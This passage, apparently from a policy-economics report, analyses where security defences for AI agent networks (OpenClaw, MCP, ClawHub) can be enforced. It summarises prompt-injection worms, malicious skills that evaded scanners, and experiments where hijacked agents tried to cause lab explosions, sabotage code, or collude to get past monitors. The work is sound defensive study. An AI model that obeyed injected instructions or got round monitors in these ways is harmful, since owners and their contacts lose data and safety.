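Whether owners buy too little protection or too much depends on whether an attacker has to choose between victims. A person breaking into companies by hand has limited time, so better security at one company can send the attacker to another. A worm, by contrast, tries every contact it can reach, and a malicious skill harms whoever installs it. Marta's protection therefore doesn't send more copies of the worm to her clients, and it may spare them some. AI may also reduce attackers' need to choose, because an attacker with many agents can attack more victims at once.

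The case for a requirement is clearest for limits on an agent's outgoing messages. These limits mostly protect people other than the agent's owner, so e in Choi's model would be high. Bono's argument gives little reason to expect owners to adopt too much of this defence, because limiting outgoing messages does not make their own files a less attractive target.

Gateway passwords and other locks are harder to judge. A lock protects its owner and may send a selective attacker to someone else, so some owners could spend too much on locks. But an open gateway also lets an attacker use Marta's agent against her contacts, as in Kunreuther and Heal's model. A password that takes little effort to set up and blocks most attacks is probably worth having everywhere, but an expensive lock that only makes one firm slightly harder to break into than its competitors may not be.

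In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, a firm that spends more on detection pushes attackers towards methods it can't detect, including those that cause irreversible harm. Their underinvestment result is therefore a stronger argument for requiring limits on what agents can do than for requiring monitoring.

Nobody has fitted any of these models to data from agent networks. The infection rates from the AgentWorm trials don't give q on their own, because they measure how often an attempt succeeds, and q also depends on how often attempts happen. There are no comparable measurements of how much outsiders lose for each euro an owner loses, or of how many attackers move on when they meet a protected agent. The models can therefore show the direction of the incentives, but not yet the size of the shortfall.

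In the models, owners also know the risks and weigh them against the cost. An owner who has never heard of the sandbox setting can't make that comparison. A clear warning during set-up might be enough for owners who would protect themselves if they knew the risks, but it wouldn't change the decision of an informed owner whose protection mostly benefits other people.

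## Where in the system a defence can be made compulsory

If owners won't adopt a defence to protect others, someone else has to impose it. The protocol's maintainers, software developers, marketplaces, platforms, hosting companies and network operators could each do this at a different point in the system. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, recommends giving each party guidance for the layers it directly controls. Compulsory defences are limited in the same way, because a party can enforce only a defence that it can check or supply itself.

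### Conformance tests for a protocol

A conformance test is a program that connects to a client or server and checks whether it follows the specification. Under Model Context Protocol's proposal 2484, now adopted, a protocol change that other nodes can observe becomes final only after somebody has written a conformance test for it. A file published with the test has to list every MUST and SHOULD in the change, along with the check that covers it or the reason it has no check. The July 2026 revision was the first to follow this rule, according to Carleton (2026), an MCP maintainer at Anthropic.

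Breaking a MUST counts as a failure, breaking a SHOULD only produces a warning, and a MAY needs no test. The testing rule isn't retroactive, so many of the gaps that Yang, Bai and Lu found in the SDKs may never get a test. It also exempts behaviour that other nodes can't observe. Marta's client would compare a tool's new description with the approved one internally, so a test probably wouldn't cover that check.

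The rule binds people who propose changes to MCP. Under Model Context Protocol's guidelines for proposals, a change can become final while an SDK still lacks the feature. Developers of official SDKs run the tests themselves and publish the results. *SDKs Tiering System* (Harper and Weinberger, 2025) sets a pass rate of 100% for the top tier and 80% for the middle one, with no minimum for the lowest. A working group may demote an SDK that fails tests continuously for four weeks, according to Model Context Protocol's page on tiers. A demoted SDK and the servers built with it still work.

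Unofficial SDKs and running servers are tested only if their developers or operators choose to run the tests. In a September talk, Carleton introduced a hosted version of the tests for clients and servers already in use. The test package has a separate set of authentication tests for clients, though its description on Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/conformance* page called version 0.1.9 unstable.

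Tests can protect the nodes at both ends of a connection, but each test covers only one end. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that, since July, a client that registers automatically must state whether it is a web or a native application, so that the login service can apply the right checks. Testing the client can show that the client sends this information, but not that the login service uses it.

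### Software that refuses to start

OpenClaw's gateway has a start-up check that requires authentication before the gateway listens to a network. The check is compulsory for everyone who runs an unmodified recent version, but not for those who run older or modified versions. It protects the owner and also the owner's contacts, whom an attacker could otherwise reach through the agent.

OpenClaw's developers once removed the setting "none", which turns gateway authentication off, in a code change titled *fix: harden gateway auth defaults*. A later change restored it as an option that the owner must choose explicitly, as OpenClaw's revised documentation shows. The setting is reasonable for an owner who uses the gateway only from the machine it runs on, but it becomes risky if a proxy later makes the gateway reachable from outside.

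An MCP SDK could use a similar check to stop developers from opening a server to the network without a login. But authorization is optional in MCP, so the SDK would be stricter than the protocol. Developers who found the check inconvenient could switch to an SDK without it and still conform to MCP.

### Sandboxes the agent cannot switch off

A sandbox can be compulsory for an agent even if its owner chose whether to install it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends enforcing limits on tools and actions from outside the agent's reasoning, where a prompt injection can't override them. NVIDIA's NemoClaw does this for OpenClaw by running the agent inside a separate program, OpenShell, which checks network connections, file access, requests to the operating system and calls to the language model against a written policy. ClawKit's *nvidia-nemoclaw* listing describes NemoClaw as alpha software, an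 early version that may change without notice.

OpenShell can block an action that the policy forbids while the agent continues with its other work. This control does not apply to anyone who installs OpenClaw in the ordinary way. An employer could require its staff to run agents only inside such a sandbox, but nobody has that authority over Marta.

This sandbox, like OpenClaw's own, mainly protects the owner's files, but its network policy can also protect other people by limiting whom the agent can contact. But Marta's agent needs WhatsApp to do its job, so a policy that filters by network address would still let it send a poisoned invoice to her clients.

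### Screening on ClawHub

Marketplace screening deals directly with harm to others, because it mainly protects the people who install an add-on, not its publisher. After the malicious uploads of early 2026, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to examine every skill on ClawHub. VirusTotal looks up the skill's fingerprint in its records and, if it finds no verdict, uses a language model to analyse the instructions and code. Under the February rules, ClawHub approved skills rated benign, left suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It rescanned skills daily in case a clean one became malicious.

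In June, OpenClaw moved the check ahead of publication. An AI agent called ClawScan now reads the results of several scanners and gives the final verdict. Of 67,453 skill versions, it rated 25,504 (38%) suspicious and 206 malicious. If ClawHub blocked only the malicious ones, as in February, the compulsory screening stopped about one version in 330, and ClawHub relied on users to read a warning for the 38% rated suspicious.

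The three scanners rarely agreed. SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner for risks specific to agents, flagged almost half of all versions but only 14 of the 206 that ClawScan classified as malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206. OpenClaw says this is because the scanners look for different things, which is plausible. But ClawScan received the scanners' results before classifying the versions, so these figures don't measure how accurate SkillSpector or VirusTotal was. They also don't show how many malicious skills ClawScan missed.

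Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that got through ClawHub's earlier system between February and May 2026. One used the same fake-prerequisite trick as the first campaign and passed the automated audit. Another hid its malicious command in a file padded with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. A different security firm had publicly exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub removed all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five cases don't give a failure rate.

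One of the five skills shows why a check at publication isn't enough. It gave financial advice, and each time it ran, it fetched a list of products and paid referral links from the publisher's website. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without uploading a new version, so even a daily scan of the uploaded files would have found nothing new.

ClawHub has added some firmer rules. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub rejects skills that contain compiled Python files until the maker of one of its scanners fixes a flaw that prevents the scanner from reading them. Publishers who show signs of abuse get an automatic warning and may then face automatic action against their account, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. Most ratings are still advice. Users are told to be careful with skills rated "Review" or "Warn", and only a "Malicious" rating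 comes with an instruction not to install.

Owners can avoid the screening by installing a skill from somewhere else. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers direct users to vetted tools while still letting them add their own. A warning can also fail to stop users. ClawHub's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* page marked a third party's installer for the sandbox as suspicious and told users to avoid it if they couldn't verify the publisher, but still offered it for download.

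### Registries and platforms that check identity

The official MCP Registry, a public directory of tool servers, verifies who publishes each entry. According to the Model Context Protocol's publishing guide, a publisher must log in through GitHub or prove control of a web domain, and the server's name must match that account or domain. If the importing firm owned example.com, its server's name would begin with "com.example". An attacker could not publish a server under that name without taking over the domain or its credentials, but could buy a similar domain and use a name that people might mistake for the firm's.

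Publishers must pass an identity check to list a server in the Model Context Protocol registry. The registry leaves security scanning of the code to others, according to Model Context Protocol. Its moderation policy describes the registry as "quite permissive" and limits removals to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, so a missing login is not grounds for removal.

Other platforms check the identity of agents that want to use them, as an MCP server does when its authorization is switched on. Every caller on that route must pass the check, which protects the server and the people whose data it holds, but not the caller. A hijacked agent with a valid token still passes, because the token identifies an account and doesn't show who is controlling the agent.

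A platform must also be able to withdraw access. Yang and colleagues point out that a network with changing membership has to update trust and revocation as agents join, leave or take on new roles. A ClawHub ban, for example, stops an account from using its access tokens. But a ban achieves little if the attacker can easily open another account. On Moltbook, removing one agent would have had little effect on an owner with dozens more.

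### Hosting companies

A hosting company can see whether a customer's machine accepts connections from strangers, and it can block them outside the machine, where the customer's software can't interfere. It could try to use each new agent or tool server without a credential and close the port if that worked. In SecurityScorecard's scan, 45% of the exposed OpenClaw instances were on Alibaba Cloud, so one company's rule could have covered thousands of owners. The rule wouldn't cover agents on laptops like Marta's, or those with a less strict host.

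E2B's quick-start guide, by contrast, is only a recommendation. A customer who copies its commands gets a gateway token, but customers can also write their own commands and choose other settings. A host-level block would protect the customer and anyone an intruder could attack from the customer's machine, but it wouldn't stop a worm that arrived through an approved chat.

### Rules enforced between agents

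Most of these checks happen when somebody publishes, starts or logs in to something. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, propose checking every message and outside action as it happens. They argue that many existing defences rely on the agent to protect itself, for example through safety instructions in its prompt, so an attacker who manipulates the agent can also get past the defence. Network engineers have long dealt with machines they can't trust by enforcing the rules between the machines.

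In the August 2026 proposal, each agent has a sidecar, a program that runs beside it and handles all its tool calls, messages, file access and network traffic. A central service called the control plane holds the rules and sends them to the sidecars. Agents have no access to the control plane, so a hijacked agent can't rewrite the rules. The defence works only if the agent can't reach anything outside except through its sidecar. Tran and colleagues take this condition from Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks in which a central controller set the rules and simple switches applied them.

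When the agent tries to do something, the sidecar holds the request. Fixed rules settle clear cases, such as whether the agent may use a certain tool or contact a certain address. The sidecar sends other cases to a second component, which assesses them based on the sensitivity of the data, the agent's role, the user's request and the agent's recent actions. The sidecar then allows the request, removes part of it, denies it or asks a person to approve it.

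The agent starts with no permission to send data anywhere. For each task, it receives narrow, temporary permissions that specify a destination, a type of data and a purpose. Only the policy authority can issue these permissions.

Fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but they are not enough to stop it from telling an approved service too much. For example, Tran and colleagues note that medical details are appropriate in a health app but not in a restaurant booking. They use the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's framework for assessing a flow of information, which considers the sender's role, the recipient's role, the person the information concerns, its type and the terms on which people share it. A program could check these five things each time one agent sends data to another.

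Suppose Marta's agent runs behind a sidecar and opens the poisoned invoice. It tries to upload her documents to an address it has no permission to use, and a fixed rule blocks the upload. It then tries to forward the invoice to her clients. The fixed rules may allow this, because sending clients documents is part of the agent's normal work. The second component would have to detect that nobody had asked the agent to send this invoice to these people in order to stop the message.

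The sidecar would protect Marta from a leak and could protect her clients from the attack. She therefore has a selfish reason to install it, which she lacks for a simple limit on outgoing messages, though the part that protects her clients is less reliable. The sidecars judge context using models that the control plane specifies, so their judgments share some of the weaknesses of the agent's own. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use the agent to supply misleading context. They also note that agents that create helpers or find new tools during a task are difficult to handle, because nobody can write all the rules for them in advance.

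The paper presents a design and reports no experiment, so it is unknown how many attacks the design would stop, how often it would block legitimate work, and how much it would slow agents down. The design also depends on an organisation being able to route all its agents' traffic through sidecars. The importing firm could do this for its own agents, but not for Marta's.

A simpler checkpoint has become easier to build. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a network gateway (a separate machine that traffic passes through, unlike OpenClaw's gateway) has been able since July 2026 to route MCP requests by a header that names the method, without inspecting the whole message. The gateway could apply stricter rules to requests that run a tool than to requests that only list tools, but the header doesn't show whether a particular use of a tool is harmful.

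### An open tool server under each arrangement

Suppose the importing firm puts its invoice server on the internet without a login. The software has no other fault, and the firm isn't trying to deceive anyone. The table shows what would happen to the server at each point of enforcement. Somebody could build the checks marked "possible" from the methods above, but they aren't rules known to apply to MCP servers today.

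| Point of enforcement | What happens to the open server | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MCP conformance tests | It can pass, because authorization is optional | Strangers can read the invoices |
| Start-up check in the SDK (possible) | It doesn't start on a network address | The firm uses another SDK, or puts a proxy in front of a local server |
| Sandbox around the server | It starts and accepts strangers | They can read the invoices, but not the rest of the machine |
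| MCP Registry | The registry lists it once the firm proves its identity | The listing helps strangers find it |
| Platform that checks only callers (possible) | The platform admits Marta's agent without testing the server | Strangers connect directly, outside the platform |
| Host that tests for open servers (possible) | The host closes the port | The firm moves the server to a computer in its office |
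| Network gateway that demands a token (possible) | Strangers can't get past the gateway | Somebody finds another route to the server |

The start-up check, the host and the network gateway stop strangers because each controls whether a connection can be made. The other arrangements test something else, or test it where a failure doesn't affect the connection. A sidecar on Marta's side could stop her own agent from using the server, but strangers could still read the invoices.

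Two weak checks could be stronger together. If MCP required a login for servers with private data, a conformance test could show that the firm's server breaks the rule. If the registry then listed only servers that passed a live test, the firm would lose its listing until it fixed the problem. Anyone who already knew the address could still connect, so delisting would pressure the firm without closing the server.

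### Defences on the receiving side

The network gateway in the table checks requests on arrival, so it protects the firm even if none of its clients has any defence. Because a receiving-side defence doesn't need the sender's cooperation, it is valuable in a network with low coverage, where most senders may be unsafe.

In the earlier example, Marta had less than a 2% chance of avoiding any loss from her six unprotected clients. Suppose she installs a filter that independently blocks 90% of the harmful messages. The chance of a loss from each client falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and her chance of avoiding any loss rises to about 74% (0.95⁶). The 90% figure is invented. An attacker who can test messages against the same filter will look for one that gets through.

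A receiver can inspect only what reaches it. The firm's server can check Marta's token, limit it to reading, and require a person's approval for changes, but it can't detect that a hidden instruction caused her agent's request. Yang and colleagues warn that a local observer may miss behaviour spread across several agents or a long period. Each message may look harmless even if the messages together do damage. A central monitor could detect more of the pattern, but it would also hold a lot of private information in one place.

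Chu (2026) makes a stronger claim about these blind spots in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Chu divides agent systems into seven layers, including memory, tools and coordination between agents, and argues that a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. But a defence can work without detecting an attack. The sandbox stopped AgentWorm whether or not the model recognised the attack. A receiver can likewise reduce harm from attacks it can't identify by limiting what any message can make its agent do.

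Tran and colleagues leave incoming traffic for future work because it is harder to check than outgoing traffic. A sidecar controls its own agent's messages, but a malicious sender can choose a channel that the receiver's sidecar can't inspect, or hide or falsify the information that sidecar needs to make a decision. They suggest that senders attach verifiable labels in a format agreed in advance.

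Labels would make the receiver depend on its neighbours again, unless it refused every unlabelled message. The importing firm could probably insist on labels, because its clients need its invoices, but Marta might lose clients if she did the same.

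## What compulsory defences cost and how they fail

An agent that distrusts the messages it receives is harder to hijack, but it may refuse reasonable requests. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated laboratory where an attacker compromised one member of a team. The "tax" is the cooperation a team loses when its members become more secure.

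### A laboratory with one compromised agent

Seven agents ran the laboratory. Atlas managed the work, Deng controlled a robot that mixed chemicals, and all seven could send messages and run code. After two messages of normal work, the researchers sent one of the other five agents a malicious instruction intended to make the robot mix chemicals that would explode. In one run, the hijacked agent told Atlas that terrorists were using the laboratory and that the whole team had to be notified.

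The researchers tested four defences, applying each one to every agent. Passive instructions told the agents to beware of suspicious messages, and active instructions also told them to stop such messages from spreading. The other two defences were "vaccines", false memories of receiving a malicious request and handling it safely. With the passive vaccine, the agent remembered refusing the request, and with the active one, it also remembered warning its colleagues. None of the instructions or memories mentioned explosions.

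| Defence | Runs without an explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% |

Each row covers 180 runs, 36 for each of five models. The active vaccine beat the active instructions by only four runs, so their order in the ranking means little. More than half of the active vaccine's gain came from the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, which rose from 50% to 86%.

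To measure cooperation, the researchers took 30 agents from ordinary runs, added a defence to each, and gave them harmless but unusual instructions. The defended agents tended to accept fewer of these, though only in some models. The test measured willingness to accept unusual requests, not how much work the agents completed. Some of the drop may be desirable, since questioning a strange request is often part of an assistant's job.

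The other models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI released all five in 2024, and newer models have superseded them.

### The same trade-off in newer models

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested teams built on newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one experiment, several agents repaired faults in shared software while a compromised agent tried to sabotage the code. One defence had a separate model summarise everything the tools returned before the working agent read it. The summaries lost information, and the share of faults the team repaired fell by 9.2 percentage points, whether or not there was an attack.

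Another defence, a monitor that judged each action, wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents tried again and the number of finished tasks didn't measurably change. The monitor cut the compromised agent's success rate from 72% to 12%, while the summaries cut it only to 48%. A more lenient monitor gave no false alarms, but attacks succeeded 30% of the time.

In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) tested their guardrail on GPT-5.6-Terra, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Grok-4.3. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 27–31% to 4–9%. On harmless tasks, the guarded agents' performance stayed within the statistical margin the researchers had set around that of the undefended agents. Four of the eight rival defences also reduced successful attacks but often made the agents worse at normal work. These results come from the guardrail's developers, at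 Oracle, who measured usefulness only when nobody was attacking.

During an attack, a defence can increase the work an agent finishes, because a hijacked agent may abandon its task. *ATrust* (2026) reports gains of 5 to 38 percentage points over undefended agents on one benchmark. *SAIGuard* (2026) also reports higher accuracy, but its comparison is with the strongest rival defence, so undefended agents might still be more accurate. The net effect on an agent's work therefore depends on the defence and on how often the agent meets an attacker. When attacks are rare, the owner mostly sees work lost to false alarms.

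### Small and open-source developers

A mandate can require nearly as much work from a one-person project as from a large company, which has more users to spread the expense over. With MAS-Guard, for example, the developer has to specify which agents may contact each other, what each may do, and what information must not leak. These rules can fail by letting attacks through if they are too loose, or by blocking legitimate tasks if they are too strict. Kachuee and colleagues had an AI coding agent draft the rules for their experiments, but they say developers must still check and maintain them.

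Many operators are poorly placed to do that. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) addresses users such as students and office workers. It is unclear how much time or money a mandate would require from them, because the security experiments measure attacks and finished tasks, not developers' time.

The best reply is to put the duty on whoever can do the work once for everyone. OpenClaw's set-up generates a gateway token, so Marta gets a password without knowing that she needs one. An SDK could do the same for thousands of tool servers. That moves the burden to the SDK's maintainers, who may be volunteers, so a fair mandate might have to fund them. The approach also works only for defences that are the same everywhere, because nobody upstream can decide, for example, which of Marta's clients may see which invoices.

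### One rule for varied uses

In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues argue that an agent's risks emerge from the combination of its model, tools, data and surroundings. An agent that summarises public web pages and one that pays invoices may run on the same model, but a rule that suits one could be useless for the other or severely limit it.

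The experiments support this objection. FIDES, a defence that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work, stopped every leak in one of Kachuee and colleagues' benchmarks, where 23% of attacks had succeeded without it. In another, it only reduced successful attacks from 45% to 39%. The monitor that worked well for Hagag and colleagues against a single compromised agent left the success rate of two colluding agents at 30%, because each action looked harmless on its own.

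A mandate could instead require a result and leave the method open, though a result is harder to verify than a setting. For example, a platform might require that an agent have only the access its current task needs. *ATrust* works roughly this way, starting with narrow limits and widening them as the task requires. It reports that fixed limits often reduce usefulness much more.

Kachuee and colleagues also tested MAS-Guard's fixed checks by themselves. These covered permitted routes, message formats and capabilities, which ordinary code can verify. They reduced successful attacks only from 27.1% to 26.4%, and nearly all the protection came from models that judged content. However, the benchmarks mostly tested manipulation of agents through channels they already used. Fixed rules are still useful for keeping strangers out of those channels, as a password does, and they suit that task much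 better than identifying dangerous messages.

### The same weakness in every node

If every node has to run the same defence, an attacker who defeats it once can defeat it everywhere. In a related study of ordinary software, *Cloud Implications on Software Network Structure and Security Risks*, August, Niculescu and Shin (2014) found that offering a cloud version alongside the version customers install themselves diversifies the risk and can greatly increase the software's value.

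The epidemic model of AgentWorm gives a rough idea of how many different defence products a network of agents would need. With the average infection rate and half of all infections cleaned up each cycle, 68% of agents had to be immune to stop an outbreak. If every agent has a defence, the agents are split evenly among several products, and the worm defeats one product completely, two products would leave only 50% of agents immune, while four would leave 75% immune, enough for the outbreak to die out. If owners clean up only 5% of infections per cycle, 98.3% of agents have to be immune. Each product could then protect no more than about 1.7% of agents, so the network would need about 60 products.

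Variety therefore helps mainly where owners also find and remove infections quickly. But each of four products gets less testing than a single one would, and an attacker may defeat more than one. A mandate can allow variety by requiring a function, such as isolation from the owner's files, rather than a particular product. Agents can also share a weakness without a mandate. In the GitHub survey of OpenClaw settings, none of the 82 files had a sandbox switched on.

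### Logins that exist in form only

Padilla found that static tokens on MCP servers were often empty or predictable, which made those servers about as safe as ones with no login. His evidence comes from the cases he reported as security advisories, so it doesn't show how common this is among all servers with tokens.

Suppose the importing firm's server compares the token in each request with one stored in its settings, and whoever installed it left the stored token blank. The server will then accept a request that carries an empty token, because the two match. A simple test that sends no token would not reveal this flaw, because the server rejects that request with a 401 error, and an auditor who reads the settings would see that token authentication is on.

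A guessable token fails in a similar way. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and a program that makes 100 guesses a second can try them all in under three hours unless the server limits attempts. A random 128-bit token has about 10³⁸ possible values, which is too many to search this way.

A test of behaviour makes the requests that an attacker would make and records whether the server refuses them.

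| Request | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| No token | No login |
| Empty token | A blank stored token |
| Tokens from published guides, and common passwords | A copied or guessable token |
| Many wrong tokens in quick succession | No limit on guessing |
| A valid read-only token, used to change a file | A login without working authorization |
| A valid token for another server | No check of whom the token is for |

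The result of a security test also depends on where the tester connects from. *ASTELD* (2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw in which a malicious web page open in the owner's browser guessed the gateway's secret. The browser ran on the same machine as the gateway, so the page could reach the gateway even though it was closed to the internet. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) adds that by default the gateway exempted local connections from strict authentication. A tester connecting from the internet would have found the port closed and reported no problem.

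More elaborate logins can also meet a requirement in form without being secure. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in all 119 OAuth servers they tested. A node can also pass a genuine test and still endanger its neighbours. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored the maximum of 100 for resisting malicious prompts, but still scored 0.62 for infectiousness once harmful instructions were circulating in the robots' own messages.

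Empty tokens are a better reason to test behaviour, and to repeat the test without warning, than to drop the requirement. Such tests catch neglect better than fraud, because an operator who recognises the tester's address can refuse its requests and admit everyone else's.

### Evasion, habit and misplaced trust

Cases of people switching defences off are well documented. E2B's guide had users set insecure flags to get OpenClaw's control interface working, and OpenClaw's developers removed the option to run the gateway without authentication, then restored it. Tunay Tunca, who studied the economics of patches (repairs to flawed software), told Government Technology that many users also install patches late because installation takes time or money.

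Users may avoid a compulsory check by moving to a fork, a modified copy of the software, though this is so far a prediction. One programmer could publish a version of OpenClaw without the check, and others could install it without technical skill. Nodes that refuse unprotected callers would make the fork less appealing, but only if they could recognise it.

Approval by habit is also a prediction, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose Marta had to approve or reject anything that a monitor as error-prone as the one Hagag and colleagues tested would have blocked, and that one task in 1,000 involved an attack. Over 1,000 tasks, she would receive requests for about 280 harmless tasks and at most one real attack. She could approve everything and be right more than 99% of the time, so she would probably stop reading the requests.

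In the experiment, the monitor gave the agents another chance without asking anyone, and most false alarms did little harm. Kachuee and colleagues use a similar step, in which the guardrail flags what looks wrong and the agent can correct itself. They suggest asking the user mainly about ambiguous or sensitive actions, which keeps requests rare enough to notice.

A defence can also backfire if the owner gives a protected agent more power. Choi's model predicts this, but nobody has measured it in agent networks. If a sandbox cut the chance of a harmful incident by four fifths, and Marta then gave her agent access that made each incident five times as harmful, the expected harm would be the same as before she added the sandbox. Relying on a single check can be a mistake even when the check works as designed. In one of Kachuee and colleagues' tests, the guardrail inside the agent approved a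 request that widened access from one student's quiz to the records of every student. A separate check on the agent's role blocked the request.

### Mandates, subsidies and usage taxes

Governments and platforms can also pay people to protect themselves or charge them for the risk they create. *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (Terrence August and Tunay Tunca, 2006) compares these policies in a model of software whose unpatched users put one another at risk. Tunca (2004), under the same title, describes a market in which some users patch the software and others leave it unpatched, making the network less secure.

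| Software | Conditions | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | Patching cost and security risk both high | Subsidy (a rebate for patching) |
| Sold | Either one low | Leave patching to users |
| Free | Both low | Subsidy |
| Free | All other cases | Tax on using the software |

Mandatory patching is never the best policy in these results. A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose free software is worth v to each person, with v spread evenly from 0 to 100 euros. Patching costs c and protects completely. If a share u of people use the software unpatched, each of them expects to lose ruv, where r measures the risk. A person patches if ruv is greater than c, so the unpatched users are those with v below c/(ru). They make up a share c/(100ru) of everyone, and this share has to equal u. Therefore

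u = √(c/(100r)).

With c = 8 and r = 0.5, the 40% of people who value the software least don't patch. A mandate makes them pay 8 euros each to prevent losses that are mostly smaller, and anyone who values the software at less than 8 euros gives it up. The table shows the average benefit per person in euros, after patching costs and losses. Subsidies and taxes count as transfers, not losses.

| Policy | c = 8, r = 0.5 | c = 40, r = 1.6 |
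|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 20.0 |
| Mandatory patching | 42.3 | 18.0 |
| Best subsidy (a third of c) | 43.7 | 20.9 |
| Best usage tax | 43.6 | 21.6 |

The tax works well when patching costs and security risk are high, because it drives out people who get little from the software, and they are the ones who leave it unpatched.

This case against mandates relies on the simplified version, in which unpatched users harm only one another. A hijacked agent can also harm people who don't use the software, such as those listed in the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found. If each unprotected agent cost outsiders 3.20 euros, the mandate in the first column would do as well as no policy. If it cost them more than the 8 euros that protection costs, nobody should run an unprotected agent, and a mandate would produce the best outcome. The argument for a mandate is therefore strongest for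 cheap defences against large harm to others, provided they work.

A usage tax on OpenClaw would be hard to collect because anyone can copy the software for free, though a hosting company could add the tax to its bills. It would also charge careful and careless owners alike. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* studies a charge only for users who want the right not to patch, and finds that it greatly reduces the number of unpatched users. This charge can make people worse off overall if automatic patching is already cheap, and it helps most where few people update automatically. A platform could likewise charge owners who run agents without a sandbox, but it would first have to identify those agents, as it would to enforce a mandate.

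Patching also differs from some agent defences because users have to repeat it. A password generated at installation takes the owner almost no effort, and the mandate's disadvantage in the model disappears as the owner's cost, c, approaches zero. The choice between a mandate and a subsidy matters more for defences that need regular work, such as a guardrail whose rules have to change with the business.

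*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* makes a similar distinction for software vendors. It recommends security standards where there is little risk of zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before a patch exists, because vendors in that situation have too little reason to secure their software. Where the risk is higher, it recommends that vendors share the cost of patching. Missing passwords fit the first case because the remedy is well known. Prompt injection is closer to the second because attackers keep rewording their messages and owners have to keep updating their filters.

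## What happened when earlier networks made protections compulsory

No published study seems to have counted exposed agents before and after a framework changed its defaults. Several groups have counted exposed OpenClaw instances, but their figures can't be used for a before-and-after comparison. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 on 31 January 2026, when OpenClaw already accepted connections only from its own machine by default. *ASTELD* cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March, but the software was probably gaining users quickly in those weeks, and methods differ between scans. Censys searched for page titles containing two of OpenClaw's earlier names, so its count would fall if owners moved to a version with a new title, even if every gateway stayed exposed.

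The nearest evidence comes from older networks. MongoDB and Amazon changed their defaults, and Google and Yahoo set conditions for accepting bulk mail, but internet providers mostly remained free to decide whether to stop forged traffic. None of the four cases was a controlled experiment, so each result has other possible causes.

### MongoDB stops listening to the internet

MongoDB is a database program that developers often run on rented servers. Many copies used to accept connections from anywhere on the internet without a password. Most were probably test installations, according to DBTA's *No Need to Feel Insecure with MongoDB*, but one belonged to CloudPets, a maker of connected toys, and an attacker took 10 gigabytes of private information from it. Attacks on these databases harmed their owners and the people whose data they held.

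The developers changed the default in two steps. MongoDB says that from version 2.6, the official packages for two families of Linux systems accepted connections only from the local machine by default. MongoDB's *Bind to localhost by default* (2017) announced the same change for all other ways of installing the program, starting with version 3.6. Owners then had to set another address before strangers could connect, but the new default did not add a password.

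The first step produced no visible improvement. Security Affairs reported that John Matherly, founder of the search engine Shodan, found nearly 30,000 MongoDB servers without authentication in July 2015 and about 5,000 more by December. In Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid*, he guessed that hosting companies' ready-made system images still contained old versions of MongoDB. BetaNews' *Security researcher finds 685TB of unprotected MongoDB data* quotes a second guess, that people had upgraded MongoDB but kept their old, insecure configuration files.

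In January 2017, attackers began erasing open databases and demanding bitcoin for their return. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) counted about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet that month, half of them held to ransom. Victims who paid often got nothing back, according to Flare's *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back*.

SecurityWeek reports that by 2026 Flare, a security vendor, could find more than 200,000 MongoDB servers, of which only 3,100 were open to anyone. That is about a tenth of Matherly's count. The second change of default probably contributed, because an owner now has to expose a database deliberately. But the ransom campaign also gave owners a strong reason to close their servers, and Flare may have searched differently from Shodan. Nobody has separated these effects. Attackers had ransomed nearly half of the 3,100 open servers.

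### Amazon S3 changes new storage only

Amazon's S3 service stores customers' files in containers called buckets. The Block Public Access setting overrides permissions that would open a bucket to everyone. Without it, a mistake in those permissions can expose the customer's files, including any personal data about people who never dealt with Amazon.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced in *Advanced Notice* (2022) that the setting would be on for every new bucket from April 2023, however the customer created it. Existing buckets would not change. AWS (2023) reported that the rollout began on 5 April and reached all regions by the end of the month.

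The new rule mattered only for buckets created outside Amazon's web console, such as with command-line tools, SDKs or templates, because the console had applied the setting by default since 2018. Customers can still switch the setting off. There appears to be no independent count of public buckets before and after April 2023, so it is unknown how many leaks the change prevented.

### How slowly a new default spreads

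Amazon's rule did not apply to existing buckets. MongoDB's new default applied to an existing server only if the owner upgraded and the configuration file had no saved address. A saved address overrode the default, which is why Matherly suspected old configuration files.

The delay can be long. Suppose a network stays the same size, none of its existing agents has a defence, and owners replace a share d of the remaining old agents each year. If every new agent has the defence and keeps it, coverage after t years is

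1 − (1 − d)ᵗ.

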